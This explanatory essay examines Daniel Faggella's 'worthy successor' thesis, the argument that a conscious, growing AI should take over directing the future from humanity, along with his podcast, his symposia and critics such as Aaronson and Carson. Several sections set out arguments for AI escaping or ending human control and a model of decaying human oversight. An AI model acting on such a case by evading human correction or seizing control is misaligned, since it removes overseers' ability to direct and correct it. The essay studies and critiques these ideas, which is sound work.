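# Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor": the case for AI that outgrows humanity

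## What is a "worthy successor", and how did the idea spread?

A "worthy successor" is Daniel Faggella's name for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". Posthuman here means a being or civilisation that comes after humanity and is no longer human in body or mind. Faggella gives this definition in his essay *A Worthy Successor - The Purpose of AGI*, and he believes that creating such a being is the moral purpose of the most advanced AI.

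Humans would have to decide whether a successor is worthy before handing over control, since nobody could reverse the handover afterwards. They would have to judge a mind that is assumed to be far beyond their own. Calling a successor worthy also means preferring that it take over, so someone who expects machines to take over but dreads it does not consider them worthy successors.

A worthy successor would take over the direction of life as a whole. It would decide what kinds of beings come into existence and what happens to those already here, including humans. By contrast, an AI that runs a power grid or drafts laws for a parliament to vote on has a task that the people who set it can withdraw. The definition does not require that humans die out, but they would no longer have the final say in whether they do.

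The word "gladly" in Faggella's test rules out a successor that people did not want, such as one that defeats them in a war or one to which they surrender power because their competitors already have. It also requires more than tolerance, because someone who thought humans would direct the future about as well would have no particular reason to be glad of the change. But a sufficiently persuasive machine could make people glad by misleading them. The requirement that the successor actually be morally valuable has to exclude such cases. For Faggella, a mind's moral value depends on consciousness and a capacity to keep growing.

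Faggella founded Emerj, a market research firm that studies how businesses use AI, and hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about artificial general intelligence and what comes after it. He is not an academic philosopher or an AI engineer. He has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders, according to Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview that grew out of a Panama conference on beneficial AGI. This background explains much of how his idea spread, because he already knew the people he wanted to present it to.

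The essay's date is uncertain. It was probably online by August 2024, because the earliest link to it in the podcast's listings is in the notes to the episode of 9 August. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humanity could lose control of AI, cites Faggella's position with the year 2023, but that citation is the only evidence for the earlier date.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Most discussion of what to do about it starts from human-centric alignment, the aim of making AI serve human values and stay under human direction. Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a view of this kind on Faggella's podcast in May 2024, in an episode titled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". Faggella does not accept human-centric alignment as the permanent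 goal.

Successionism is the view that AI may or should take over humanity's place, a label that covers a wide range of positions. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes the stronger form, whose supporters regard AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to hold AI down or even to align it with human values. They would hand over the world even if that meant human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* places Faggella among the more nuanced successionists, who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but adds that their position still leaves room for digital species to replace humanity as we know it. That seems a fair reading of Faggella's definition, which bars a hostile takeover but leaves the long-run fate of humans to the successor.

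The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label for a different reason. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism also want posthumans to displace the biological species, but insist that those posthumans be extensions of themselves, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Whether or not the wider charge is right, the observation usefully separates whether humanity is replaced from what replaces it. Faggella's definition refers to a posthuman intelligence but does not specify its origin. His podcast attributes the coming change to "AGI and man-machine merger" together.

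In a control succession, AI makes the decisions that steer the world. In an experiential succession, AIs are the beings whose experience matters, because people and animals have disappeared or make up only a tiny share of the minds that can feel anything.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. These AIs would be philosophically reflective, with values that shift as they think, and the handover would wait until they were aligned, coherent and well tested. Humans would not have to stop existing or mattering, and could live well indefinitely while the AIs governed.

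An experiential succession could happen without a change of control if a small human elite owned and commanded trillions of sentient AI workers, meaning workers able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The elite would still decide everything, but the machines would feel nearly all the happiness and suffering in that world.

An AI could also have control without being sentient. Unconscious software might run the planet after the last human had died, with nobody left to experience the results of its decisions. Faggella wants his successor both to have control and to be sentient, so an AI that took control but felt nothing would fail his test, however well it managed things.

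### An earlier quarrel: Page and Musk

Founders of the AI industry were having arguments like this long before Faggella's essay. In the best-known one, Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk argued at a party in California's Napa Valley in 2015. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was listening, later described the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds go free, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Musk asked how Page could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything humans care about, and Page called him a speciesist.

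Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous, both to criticise the treatment of animals. An animal in pain has an interest in the pain stopping, and it is speciesist to ignore that interest because the animal is a pig. Page's use of the word assumes that machines can also have interests, because a machine without them can't be wronged in this way. If a machine has no experiences at all, it is doubtful that preferring humans to it is a prejudice.

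The insult also left Musk's question unanswered. A person can give digital minds the weight they are due and still doubt that setting them free will turn out well. Faggella disagrees with Page here, since "worthy" implies that some successors would not be worthy, and that the outcome depends on which one people build.

Page accused Musk of favouring humans too much, but Musk's position has since become less clear. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, and in Musk's metaphor humanity is the bootloader. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to be saying that digital posthumans should replace our species, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called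 the post terrifying. However, one sentence on social media is thin evidence for a considered view.

### From an essay to a series

Faggella spread his idea mainly by interviewing other people about it. The Trajectory launched on 7 March 2024 with a five-minute introduction that set out three questions: who the powerful actors in AGI are and what drives them, what kind of posthuman future we are or should be moving towards, and what to do about it. Its first series, "AGI Destinations", had five interviews between March and June. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued against rushing to AGI, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, argued for a pause. Faggella had recorded at least one of the interviews, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, in October 2023.

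The second series, called "Worthy Successor", opened on 26 July 2024 with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The episode notes, as recorded in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*, show that the project took shape as the series went on. The notes for Bostrom's episode link to a chart that Faggella used to sort opinions about AGI, but not to the essay. The essay appears two weeks later, in the notes for the interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward). The first three episodes keep the show's old description, which spoke of "preferable and non-preferable futures". From the fourth, with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the series is described as being about the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", which puts more emphasis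 on which minds have earned the right to choose a future than on which futures people would like.

The interview series was supposed to end after six episodes. The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach* episode, an interview with a cognitive scientist released on 25 October 2024, was billed as the "sixth and final installment". Faggella turned to a series on AI governance, then released an "additional" seventh episode, with the biologist Michael Levin, on 14 March 2025. Later episodes came faster. The podcast-analytics site CastFox lists episode 14 on 31 October 2025 and episode 30 on 22 May 2026, a total of seventeen interviews in under seven months. The thirtieth, *Benjamin Bratton*, features a philosopher of technology who regards intelligence as a planet-wide process.

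Many guests on The Trajectory have reservations about the idea, and these often show in the episode titles. Bostrom's is "AGI That Saves Room for Us", and Aaronson's describes an AGI that "evolves our values without replacing them". Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, asks whether a successor exists at all. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at Berkeley, calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, keeps the word "successor" but uses it to mean a wiser civilisation that makes use of AI. Sutton, whose episode is titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", sounds much closer to Faggella.

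The series has drawn well-known scientists and philosophers into two-hour discussions of the "worthy successor". Its direct audience seems modest. CastFox roughly estimates 3,800 to 17,000 listeners per episode in the first month, based on chart positions in Italy, Argentina, Turkey and New Zealand.

### Two symposia

The idea reached the general press in June 2025, when Wired reported on a symposium Faggella had organised on what he called the "posthuman transition", held in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann's follow-up article for the technology site Futurism, *Perchance to Dream*, quoted Faggella's description of the guests on LinkedIn as founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Faggella said he held the event because people at the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity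 but do not talk about it.

That remark shows how little his case resembles the usual optimism about AI. He assumes the danger is real and asks what would make the loss worthwhile. The description of the guests may be unreliable, since it comes from the host, who had good reason to make them sound important.

A second symposium followed in New York in September 2025. Samuel reported in Vox on 28 May 2026 that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. This is better evidence than a LinkedIn post because the reporter was critical of the whole project and named the employers. It shows that some people at the companies building the most advanced AI were interested enough in the question to attend, and were willing to be seen there.

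Attending Faggella's events or appearing on his podcast does not establish that someone agrees with him. People go to such events out of curiosity, to argue, or to meet one another. Samuel's article opens with a dissenter, the former congressman Brad Carson, who says he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Carson has also been a guest on Faggella's podcast. Staff attendance doesn't show what a company's policy is, either. Samuel notes that most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values, an aim that successionists reject. To show that the idea has influenced what people do, one would need to find a decision that went differently because of it, such as one about what a laboratory trains its models to value. Neither the guest lists nor the press reports contain one.

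The attendance may still matter. In a write-up of a June 2026 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Qureshi relays her point that very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI, so their private beliefs can influence decisions that affect everyone. Sun finds it troubling that prominent voices in the field cannot even agree that humans should stay in control. If she is right, a few dozen sympathetic engineers would matter more in AI than in almost any other field. Nobody has counted how many of Faggella's guests are sympathetic, or how many of those have any say over what their employers build.

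Public discussion has spread beyond Faggella's own events. Samuel discussed her article with Sean Illing on Vox's podcast *The Gray Area*, which introduced successionism as a growing movement. In October 2026, Torres remarked that the term "AI successionism" had been circulating.

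## What would make an AI worthy of succeeding humanity?

Faggella's argument for a successor is about value in general, and machines come into it late. He pictures consciousness and moral value as a flame, and humanity as one torch that carries it. As numbered premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Consciousness, and the moral value that depends on it, may be the rarest things in the universe.
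2. Humanity carries them now.
3. Another carrier might take them further than humanity can.
4. The flame matters more than the torch.
5. Therefore, if people can make a carrier that takes the flame further, they should be glad to see it do so, even if humanity loses its place.

The claim about rarity is factual, though it rests on a moral assumption that value depends on consciousness. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and nobody knows how often life becomes conscious once it starts. Rarity doesn't make a thing valuable, but if Earth holds the only conscious beings, losing them would, on that assumption, end all value everywhere. That is as much a reason to be careful with consciousness as to spread it, because a botched handover would then be the worst thing that could happen.

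The premise that humanity carries the flame is also a factual claim, and hard to deny, but many animals can feel, so they carry it too. People differ in the range of their experience and their power over the future, so the premise needs a reason to give those differences extra weight.

Whether another carrier could go further depends partly on whether a machine can be conscious at all, which is a question of fact, and partly on what "further" means. More minds, more pleasure and new kinds of experience are different goals, and a successor could advance one while setting back another.

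The claim that the flame matters more than the torch is purely moral, and no discovery could settle it. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher and a friend of Faggella's, rejects it. Faggella told Koetsier that Yampolskiy sees the continuation of value in his own consciousness and his children's bloodline, and would give no weight to a posthuman mind, however rich its experience. A person could take a position between theirs, holding that posthuman experience counts but that people may care specially about their own kind, as parents do about their own children. They could agree that a successor would be better and still not be glad about it.

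Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. They support creating a successor, but humans could do that and continue to exist alongside it. The premises don't show that humans have to give up control, unless keeping it would hold the successor back.

### What horseshoe crabs cannot know

Faggella supports the idea of a better carrier with a comparison to horseshoe crabs, which have lived in much the same form for hundreds of millions of years. They feed, mate and perhaps feel something, but they cannot experience friendship, music or mathematics, or find out what they are missing. AGI may reach goods that are beyond humans in the same way. Talking to Koetsier, Faggella started with the "wiggling amino acid" and moved on to fish with legs, then humans. He said people experience far more richness than the amino acid, and "presumably there's as much upward richness"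 still to come.

The comparison is a good reason for humans not to assume that their pleasures are the only ones possible, since a crab that assumed this about its own would have been wrong. It is much weaker as evidence that higher goods actually exist, because it rests on one history, on one planet, told by a species that puts itself at the top. An amino acid feels nothing, so the step from amino acids to people is a step from no experience to some, and it gives no reason to expect another step of the same size. The horseshoe crab is also an awkward example, because its own lineage never led to anything higher. Its present situation isn't reassuring either, since drug companies catch and bleed hundreds of thousands of these crabs a year for blood that detects bacterial contamination.

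A crab could not have told a good human future from a bad one, and if our successors are as far beyond us as we are beyond crabs, we can't judge them either. This became the main disagreement in the interview with Aaronson, who wrote about it in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. Faggella kept suggesting that an AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and that we should accept this. Aaronson replied that if this were so, he would find it hard to have any preferences about that future.

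The reply is effective because Faggella's own test depends on a preference. To be glad that one mind rather than another will steer the future, a person has to know of some difference between them. Faggella therefore needs signs of worthiness that people can recognise in a mind more capable than their own, without understanding everything it thinks or wants.

### Sentience, autopoiesis and potentia

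At the San Francisco symposium in June 2025, Faggella named two traits of a worthy successor, consciousness and autopoiesis, according to Wired's report. He discussed the "two traits of a worthy successor" and whether an AI's sentience matters with Wright (2026) in *AI After Us*, a conversation recorded on 7 January.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-making, in the 1970s to describe what a living cell does. A cell builds the membrane and molecular machinery that keep it going, and these in turn build more of the cell. Jaeger (2023) defines autopoiesis as self-manufacture and argues that algorithms don't have it. Jaeger also thought true AGI "extremely unlikely" under current methods. That forecast looks much weaker three years later, but the point about self-manufacture doesn't depend on it. A language model can write software,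 but it does not make the chips it runs on or repair the power station that supplies their electricity.

Faggella uses "autopoiesis" more loosely than biologists do, to mean a capacity to evolve and to generate new experiences. He wants a successor that becomes something else, which the biologists' sense doesn't require, since bacteria fully meet it and have kept remaking themselves for billions of years while remaining bacteria.

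Faggella wants what he calls potentia to grow. He takes the term from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persist in its being and used the word for its power to act. Faggella uses it for roughly all the capacities by which living things keep themselves going and act on the world, from a crab's shell and claws to human memory, language and science. He told Koetsier that he would love to be part of the "blossoming" of potentia into the universe. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes potentia to mean "the spark of life", adding "as far as I can tell". That reading misses that potentia has to come in degrees if the point is to expand it, whereas a creature either has a spark or lacks it. Critics doubt that the notion is specific enough to guide a choice.

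Potentia is linked to value because new powers make new goods possible. There could be no music before there were ears, and little before there was memory. Faggella has described the successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. But something can be powerful without having moral value. A missile can do a great deal, yet nothing is good or bad for it, so Faggella needs sentience as a separate requirement.

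### A brilliant AI that feels nothing, and a blissful one that never develops

Suppose an AI outthinks every scientist, redesigns itself each year and settles other stars, but has no experiences. Despite its enormous potentia and autopoiesis, it would be unworthy by Faggella's criteria, which also require consciousness.

Some philosophers would judge this machine less harshly, because they don't base moral status on sentience. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats agency as more fundamental. It considers whether repeatedly beating a chess program in training would then be torture, since the program's value function rewards winning. The essay concedes that something in the framework is broken, but denies that agency is the problem. *Artificial Persons* (2026) focuses instead on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the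 "two moral powers": a sense of justice, and the ability to form and revise one's own idea of a good life. It argues that if AIs proved to be sentient but lacked these powers, our duties to them would be much lighter. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes communities that might treat an AI as an "ancestor" and feel bound to protect it from deletion, whether or not it could feel pain.

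These views mainly concern how people should treat an AI, whereas Faggella asks who should run the future. For example, a family may have good reason not to delete the AI that holds its memories without having any reason to let it govern. The moral powers are more relevant to his question, because a ruler with no sense of justice is dangerous no matter how much it can feel.

Conversely, an AI that is conscious and supremely happy but never changes would meet the demand for sentience and fail the demand for growth. Faggella described a similar case when Koetsier asked what he hoped for himself. He said the most humans could expect is to have their minds uploaded into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and live there through a trillion years of bliss, which might take six hours of Earth time. He called this "charity" that would last until the great intelligence decided "to do something actually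 productive with that compute".

A trillion years is about 12.5 billion human lifetimes of eighty years, more than everyone now alive will live through in total. Anyone who measured value by the total amount of pleasure would have to rank those six hours above the rest of all our lives, and would want to keep the cube running. Faggella regards the cube as a kindness to guests that takes up hardware with better uses, so he doesn't simply want to maximise happiness. He would also reject a universe packed with "hedonium", philosophers' name for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else.

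His justification for rejecting it is less clear. If growth matters because it leads to better experiences later, then a machine that had already reached the best possible experience would have no reason to develop further, and the objection to it would no longer apply. If growth matters for its own sake, then consciousness, the flame, is not the only thing of value. Faggella's best reply is probably that there is no best possible experience, because the goods beyond us have no known end. That reply would depend even more on the horseshoe crab comparison.

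His two traits also leave out concern for others, so they wouldn't rule out a mind that is conscious, always growing, and cruel. Faggella did tell Koetsier that he doesn't expect a worthy successor to come automatically from running "the first thing that smells like strong AI" on enough hardware, so he clearly thinks that more can go wrong than a lack of feeling.

### Why nobody can yet test for sentience

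A successor would have to show both growth and sentience before the handover. Observers can at least partly judge growth by watching what a system learns to do, but they can't see sentience from outside, and asking a language model whether it is sentient works badly. In *Susan Schneider*, an episode from the winter of 2025–26 with the philosopher of mind, Faggella explores how fluent chatbots can convincingly imitate consciousness without being conscious. Their training text is full of people describing pain, boredom and delight, so a model that has learned to continue such text will produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

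An observer learns little from a model's reports about its own feelings. Suppose the observer thinks a model is as likely as not to be sentient, and the model then reports being in pain. If a sentient model would produce that report 95 times in 100, and an unconscious one trained on the same text would produce it 90 times in 100, the observer's estimate that the model is sentient should rise from 50 per cent to about 51. A denial is no more useful if the developer has trained the model to deny having feelings.

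Examining an AI's inner workings would help show whether it is conscious if scientists agreed on what to look for. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a system that makes information available to many specialised parts at once, and a program might be built that way. Integrated information theory links it instead to the physical pattern of cause and effect in the hardware. On that view, an ordinary digital computer has next to no consciousness whatever program it runs, even one that satisfies global workspace theory.

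A debate in the comments under Aaronson's post shows how hard the problem is. Aaronson suspects that what makes human minds special may be that, unlike ordinary software, they can't be copied, predicted or rewound. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether, if brains turned out not to work that way, he would conclude that everyone around him was a soulless automaton. He answered that he would revise his speculation if evidence went against it. Kosoy then asked how evidence could ever do so, since no instrument measures consciousness. She imagined a scientist who secretly replaces the unknown quantum state in a baby's brain with a recorded one, so that the child could in principle be copied. The girl grows up, marries and has children, and nobody notices anything. Kosoy built the story so that, if the husband found the records, nothing in his wife's behaviour could help him decide whether to stop regarding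 her as a person.

Autopoiesis can't replace the missing test for consciousness. Schneider's episode also covers why life and consciousness "shouldn't be treated as the same thing", and if a system maintained and remade itself, that would show only that it was something like alive. Faggella told Koetsier he suspects that connecting computers directly to the brain may be part of how AGI arrives, and that staying close to neurons might help to ensure that it is "in some degree conscious or sentient". A hybrid of brain and machine would very likely be conscious, but it would be hard to tell whether the machine part was adding anything, or whether the experience would survive without the neurons.

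Replacing sentience with a criterion that shows in behaviour would make testing easier, and *Artificial Persons* recommends more work on measuring the two moral powers. It concludes that present systems don't have these powers, and adds that nobody yet knows how to turn a language model's broad understanding of morality into wise action.

### What his guests would ask for

The guest whose view is closest to Faggella's is the British cosmologist Martin Rees. His condition for succession is consciousness, as the title of his episode indicates: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to Faggella's summary in *Martin Rees*, Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone from Darwinian life to artificial minds that build successors of their own. For Rees, the tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse future, not losing our species. If successors build successors, people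 would be approving a whole line of minds based on the first, the only one they will ever meet. Faggella's definition does not emphasise this consequence.

Aaronson agrees that being made of flesh confers no special right, and calls the opposite view "meat chauvinism". He wants a successor's values to have some continuity with ours. He thinks this may be a reasonable expectation, because the Golden Rule could be a moral universal that every thriving civilisation accepts, just as each would find that 5 is a prime number. Faggella, replying under the post, hoped that Aaronson was right but suspected that the Golden Rule is mostly a mammalian habit, without a close counterpart in far greater minds. Another commenter objected that any newspaper shows that people don't live by the rule. That is a poor argument, since people's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. Faggella's doubt is harder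 to answer, because treating others as you would like to be treated benefits you among rough equals who will meet again, but a mind vastly stronger than its neighbours would gain little by it.

Bentham's Bulldog asks for less continuity than Aaronson does. In an essay for Forethought's newsletter that was not a response to Faggella, the writer prefers morally reflective AIs to ones that mirror human values with the inconsistencies removed, which might lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today. A person could approve of a reflective successor because of how it reasons, without foreseeing its conclusions. This answers the crab problem only if humans can tell careful moral reasoning from a good imitation.

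Faggella sorts people by the future they hope for: preservation, in which nobody builds anything beyond humanity; progression, in which strong AI and enhanced brains serve a world that is still human at its core; and ascension, in which intelligence develops beyond humanity. He told Koetsier that Yoshua Bengio, who spoke to him before the "Worthy Successor" series began, belongs with progression for now. Bengio wants a human core of values and sympathy for the beings alive today, and doubts that whatever an arms race produces first will make value flourish. He is open to ascension eventually, if it is much more gradual. Faggella favors ascension but thinks it may make sense to stay at progression "for a little while", so the two differ less about the next few years than about the long-term goal.

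Joscha Bach's episode is called "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games", which suggests that he values the ability to pursue aims over very long periods. That is close to the ability to survive in Faggella's own description, but it doesn't commit Bach to having humans step aside, because a long-sighted AI could also work on humanity's behalf. The title of Faggella's interview with Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, includes the phrase "a state-space of positive posthuman futures", which emphasizes a range of good outcomes instead of a single heir. If there are many good outcomes, finding that one candidate is better than humanity would not be enough to justify an irreversible handover, because people would also want to know whether they could get a better candidate by waiting.

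## Why does Faggella reject permanent human control as the goal of AI?

Faggella dismissively calls a future in which humans rule for ever the "eternal hominid kingdom". He predicts that human rule cannot last, which would make it a pointless goal for AI. He also judges that it should not last, even if people could sustain it. These claims need separate arguments, and many people who fear AI would accept the first but reject the second.

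### Can human rule last?

On a podcast covered in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella said that humanity would be "attenuated" and "fade out" soon after AGI exists. He doubts that people will have much control over minds more capable than their own. He also regards humanity as one in a long series of forms life has taken, with no special claim to permanence. He expects people to merge with machines, which could end human rule without a struggle, because the beings in charge would gradually stop being human.

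The history of life does show that no species dominates forever. A mammal species typically survives for about a million years, and in about a billion the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. But most defenders of human control would be satisfied with another ten thousand years, which is twice the length of recorded history. To argue that humans can't keep control even that long, Faggella has to rely on his prediction about the years just after AGI, and changes that took millions of years are poor evidence for that prediction.

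Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer better evidence, a model in which human control weakens without any AI rebelling. AI makes work ever cheaper to carry out, but somebody still has to check it, and checking takes human time and expertise. People acquire expertise largely by doing junior work, which firms have good reason to automate. In the simplified version of the model, a society's stock of expertise settles at

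S* = (T_m + T_sim) / d

where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim the share they spend on simulated practice, and d the rate at which expertise fades. Suppose the shares are 0.4 and 0.1 and the rate is 0.1, so that expertise settles at 5. If AI takes over three quarters of the routine work, T_m drops to 0.1 and expertise to 2. The model makes the cost of checking inversely proportional to expertise, so each check now costs two and a half times as much. To restore the old level, people would have to raise simulated practice from 0.1 to 0.4 of their time.

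In the model, human oversight decays if nobody pays to maintain it, which supports Faggella's argument. But the model also has a stable outcome in which society does pay, so it doesn't show that human control "cannot last". Catalini and colleagues put the most stress on augmentation as a remedy, which means building computing power into human judgement so that people can keep up with the machines. Faggella could fairly reply that a population augmented enough to supervise AGI might not be very hominid any more.

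Shapiro doubts that AI will replace humanity. People want to survive, he argues, so no investor will fund it. He considers the possibility that people will hand over power one compromise at a time, but isn't convinced. That possibility deserves more weight than he gives it. In the economists' model, a firm that deploys AI without checking it keeps the profit, while much of the risk falls on everyone else. Many such decisions could lead to humanity's replacement even if nobody invests in that goal.

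### Should it last?

Faggella's moral claim would stand even if checking took no effort, because it depends on his argument that consciousness and its growth matter more than the species that carries them. In the interview Sutner covered, he hoped for "a post-human intelligence that could go populate galaxies" and perhaps escape into other dimensions. Humans live for about eighty years and need air and water wherever they go. If they had to approve everything that happened, life could develop only as far and as fast as they could supervise it.

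This is a good argument against a human veto over the whole universe, but a weaker one against humans governing the Earth, or their own lives, while other minds settle elsewhere. Distance would create much of that division anyway, since an order sent to a colony a thousand light years away would take a thousand years to arrive. Faggella would need another reason for humans to give up the one planet they live on, such as a successor's need for its resources, but that need looks small when whole galaxies are available.

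Permanent control might also wrong the AIs. If they were sentient and humans owned them, they would be in servitude forever. This is a serious objection to owning sentient machines, but people could address it without putting the machines in charge, either by giving them rights or by not building them.

### Does either claim support the other?

Even if human rule will end, it does not follow that it should. Everyone dies, and doctors still have good reason to treat their patients. But the prediction does affect what is worth attempting. If humans are certain to lose control, even someone who would have preferred to keep it should want the best available successor.

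The online essay *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy AI successor is worth trying to build if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but denies that people should choose one over their own descendants because it is "better". It imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay distinguishes this from human evolution, in which humans descended from earlier apes. Someone who shares this view might build a worthy successor as a last resort but would not be glad of it, so believing that extinction is nearly inevitable is not enough to lead someone to accept Faggella's position.

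The moral judgement does not support the prediction either, since people have kept bad arrangements going for centuries. At most, believing the judgement might help make the prediction come true, because engineers who think that losing control is both certain and welcome have little reason to try to prevent it.

The two claims are also in tension, because the more certain it is that humans will lose control, the less chance they have of choosing a successor well. "I don't think we'll have much control," Faggella said, before adding that people could perhaps arrange "a nice way of bowing out". His plan requires humans to be able to choose their successor but unable to stay in control. That is possible, as parents can shape a child whom they won't be able to command at forty. But people who could compare candidates, pick the worthy one and stop the rest might also be able to stop them all.

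### Carson's alternative

Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army who is now president of the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Faggella's New York symposium that there is an option "where AI is just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave for entering probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Faggella also interviewed Carson for a series on how the United States and China will handle AGI.

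Carson's option requires only that each generation can decide what AI is for and can change its mind, not that humans stay in control forever. A society that uses AI as a tool can still create a successor later, but it can't take back power once it has handed it over. That is a strong reason for anyone unsure about Faggella's moral claim to start with Carson's option.

The difficulty is whether a tool can stay a tool once it does most of the work. Catalini and colleagues define a quantity X_A, the volume of AI work that nobody has reliably checked and that departs from what people intended:

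X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

Here L_a is the amount of AI labour in use, s_v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how closely it is aligned with human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of AI labour, 60 per cent of it verified and alignment at 0.7, X_A is 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 120. The economists propose a ceiling on X_A. If the ceiling were 60, society would have to halve its use of AI or verify 80 per cent of the work. Carson's option would require roughly this in practice, and a country that kept to such a ceiling would face pressure from any rival that did not.

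### What Faggella would have people do now

Faggella wants humanity to hand over the future, but he is in little hurry. He told Wired in 2025 that his San Francisco event was not advocating the destruction of humanity and, if anything, advocated slowing AI down to make sure it was heading in the right direction. This fits the doubt he expressed to Koetsier that the first strong AI would be worthy.

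Faggella has reason to avoid the scenarios that fail his own test: an unconscious AI displacing every creature that can feel, a conscious AI that has stopped developing, or a seizure of power by force. A race between companies or countries makes these outcomes more likely because it rewards whoever finishes first, and a laboratory that paused to check whether its model was conscious would fall behind.

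He is vaguer about the people alive today. In the near term he expects most of them to have an AI agent they can talk to all the time, which he calls "a wildly divergent change in the human experience". After AGI, the bigger question for him is how humanity fades out: "Is it friendly? Is it bad?" Fading out might mean that people have fewer children over many generations, turn into something else, or die within a few years. Even the uploaded bliss he described to Koetsier would be charity that the successor could withdraw.

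Sutner reports only that Faggella wants "the right amount" of regulation, which leaves his position unclear. His choice of guests suggests more interest in governance. He devoted episodes to Connor Leahy on "slamming the brakes" on the AGI arms race and to Andrea Miotti on a "human-first" future, though he also gave one to Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, titled "Industry First, Regulators Later". In *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, he interviewed Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who argued that technologies that confer new power start races to exploit it, and that these races tend to end badly unless the competitors coordinate. These are the guests' opinions, but Faggella's own premises also support coordination, because without it nobody gets to choose a successor.

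Much of the industry's leadership now wants to slow down as well, for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants AI to cure diseases and create abundance for people. A slowdown would serve Faggella's purpose too, but it might have to last much longer, until somebody could tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one, which would take more than better security and safety testing.

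### Sutton, Verdon and the word "successionist"

Wright and Faggella discussed whether Faggella is a "successionist". He is one in the broad sense, because he thinks a sufficiently good AI should take humanity's place in directing the future. But unlike successionists who would welcome any AI successor, he insists that it be worthy.

Richard Sutton argues in four steps that succession is inevitable: no single authority runs the world on humanity's behalf, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. The last step is doubtful because, although it fits humans and chimpanzees, the most intelligent people do not generally rule human societies, where laws and strength in numbers matter a great deal. The first step is also weaker than it looks, since governments could agree to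 limit AI without agreeing about everything else. Faggella also expects humans to lose control, but he works to influence what replaces them.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, helped to start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its supporters believe that people should build AI as fast as possible. They see life as a physical process that grows by capturing energy and, like Faggella, have no particular loyalty to biology. Unlike Faggella, Verdon trusts competition to sort good technologies from bad. But competition favours whatever spreads, so an unconscious AI that copied itself quickly could easily displace a conscious one that paused to reflect. By Faggella's standards, building as fast as possible is therefore one of the most likely ways to lose everything that matters.

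### How much should an AI's good count?

Catalini and colleagues also wrote down a formula for welfare that brings out what Faggella and his opponents disagree about. It is theirs, not his:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λV(X_A)] dt

W is total welfare over all future time. U(C_Y) is the good that people get from what they consume, and V(X_A) is the good of the AIs. The factor e^(−rt) discounts later benefits at a rate r. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, which the economists call the "Parasite View", AI is strictly a tool and whatever it consumes for its own ends is waste. At 1, the "Successor View", AIs are humanity's descendants and their consumption counts as fully as anyone's. Human consumption could then fall to nothing without making the world worse, provided the AIs gained enough.

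X_A is an odd quantity to use there because it measures misaligned, unchecked work. An AI that did exactly what people wanted would have an X_A of zero and would add nothing through this term, however happy it was. For Faggella's question, V is better read as the good of AIs in general.

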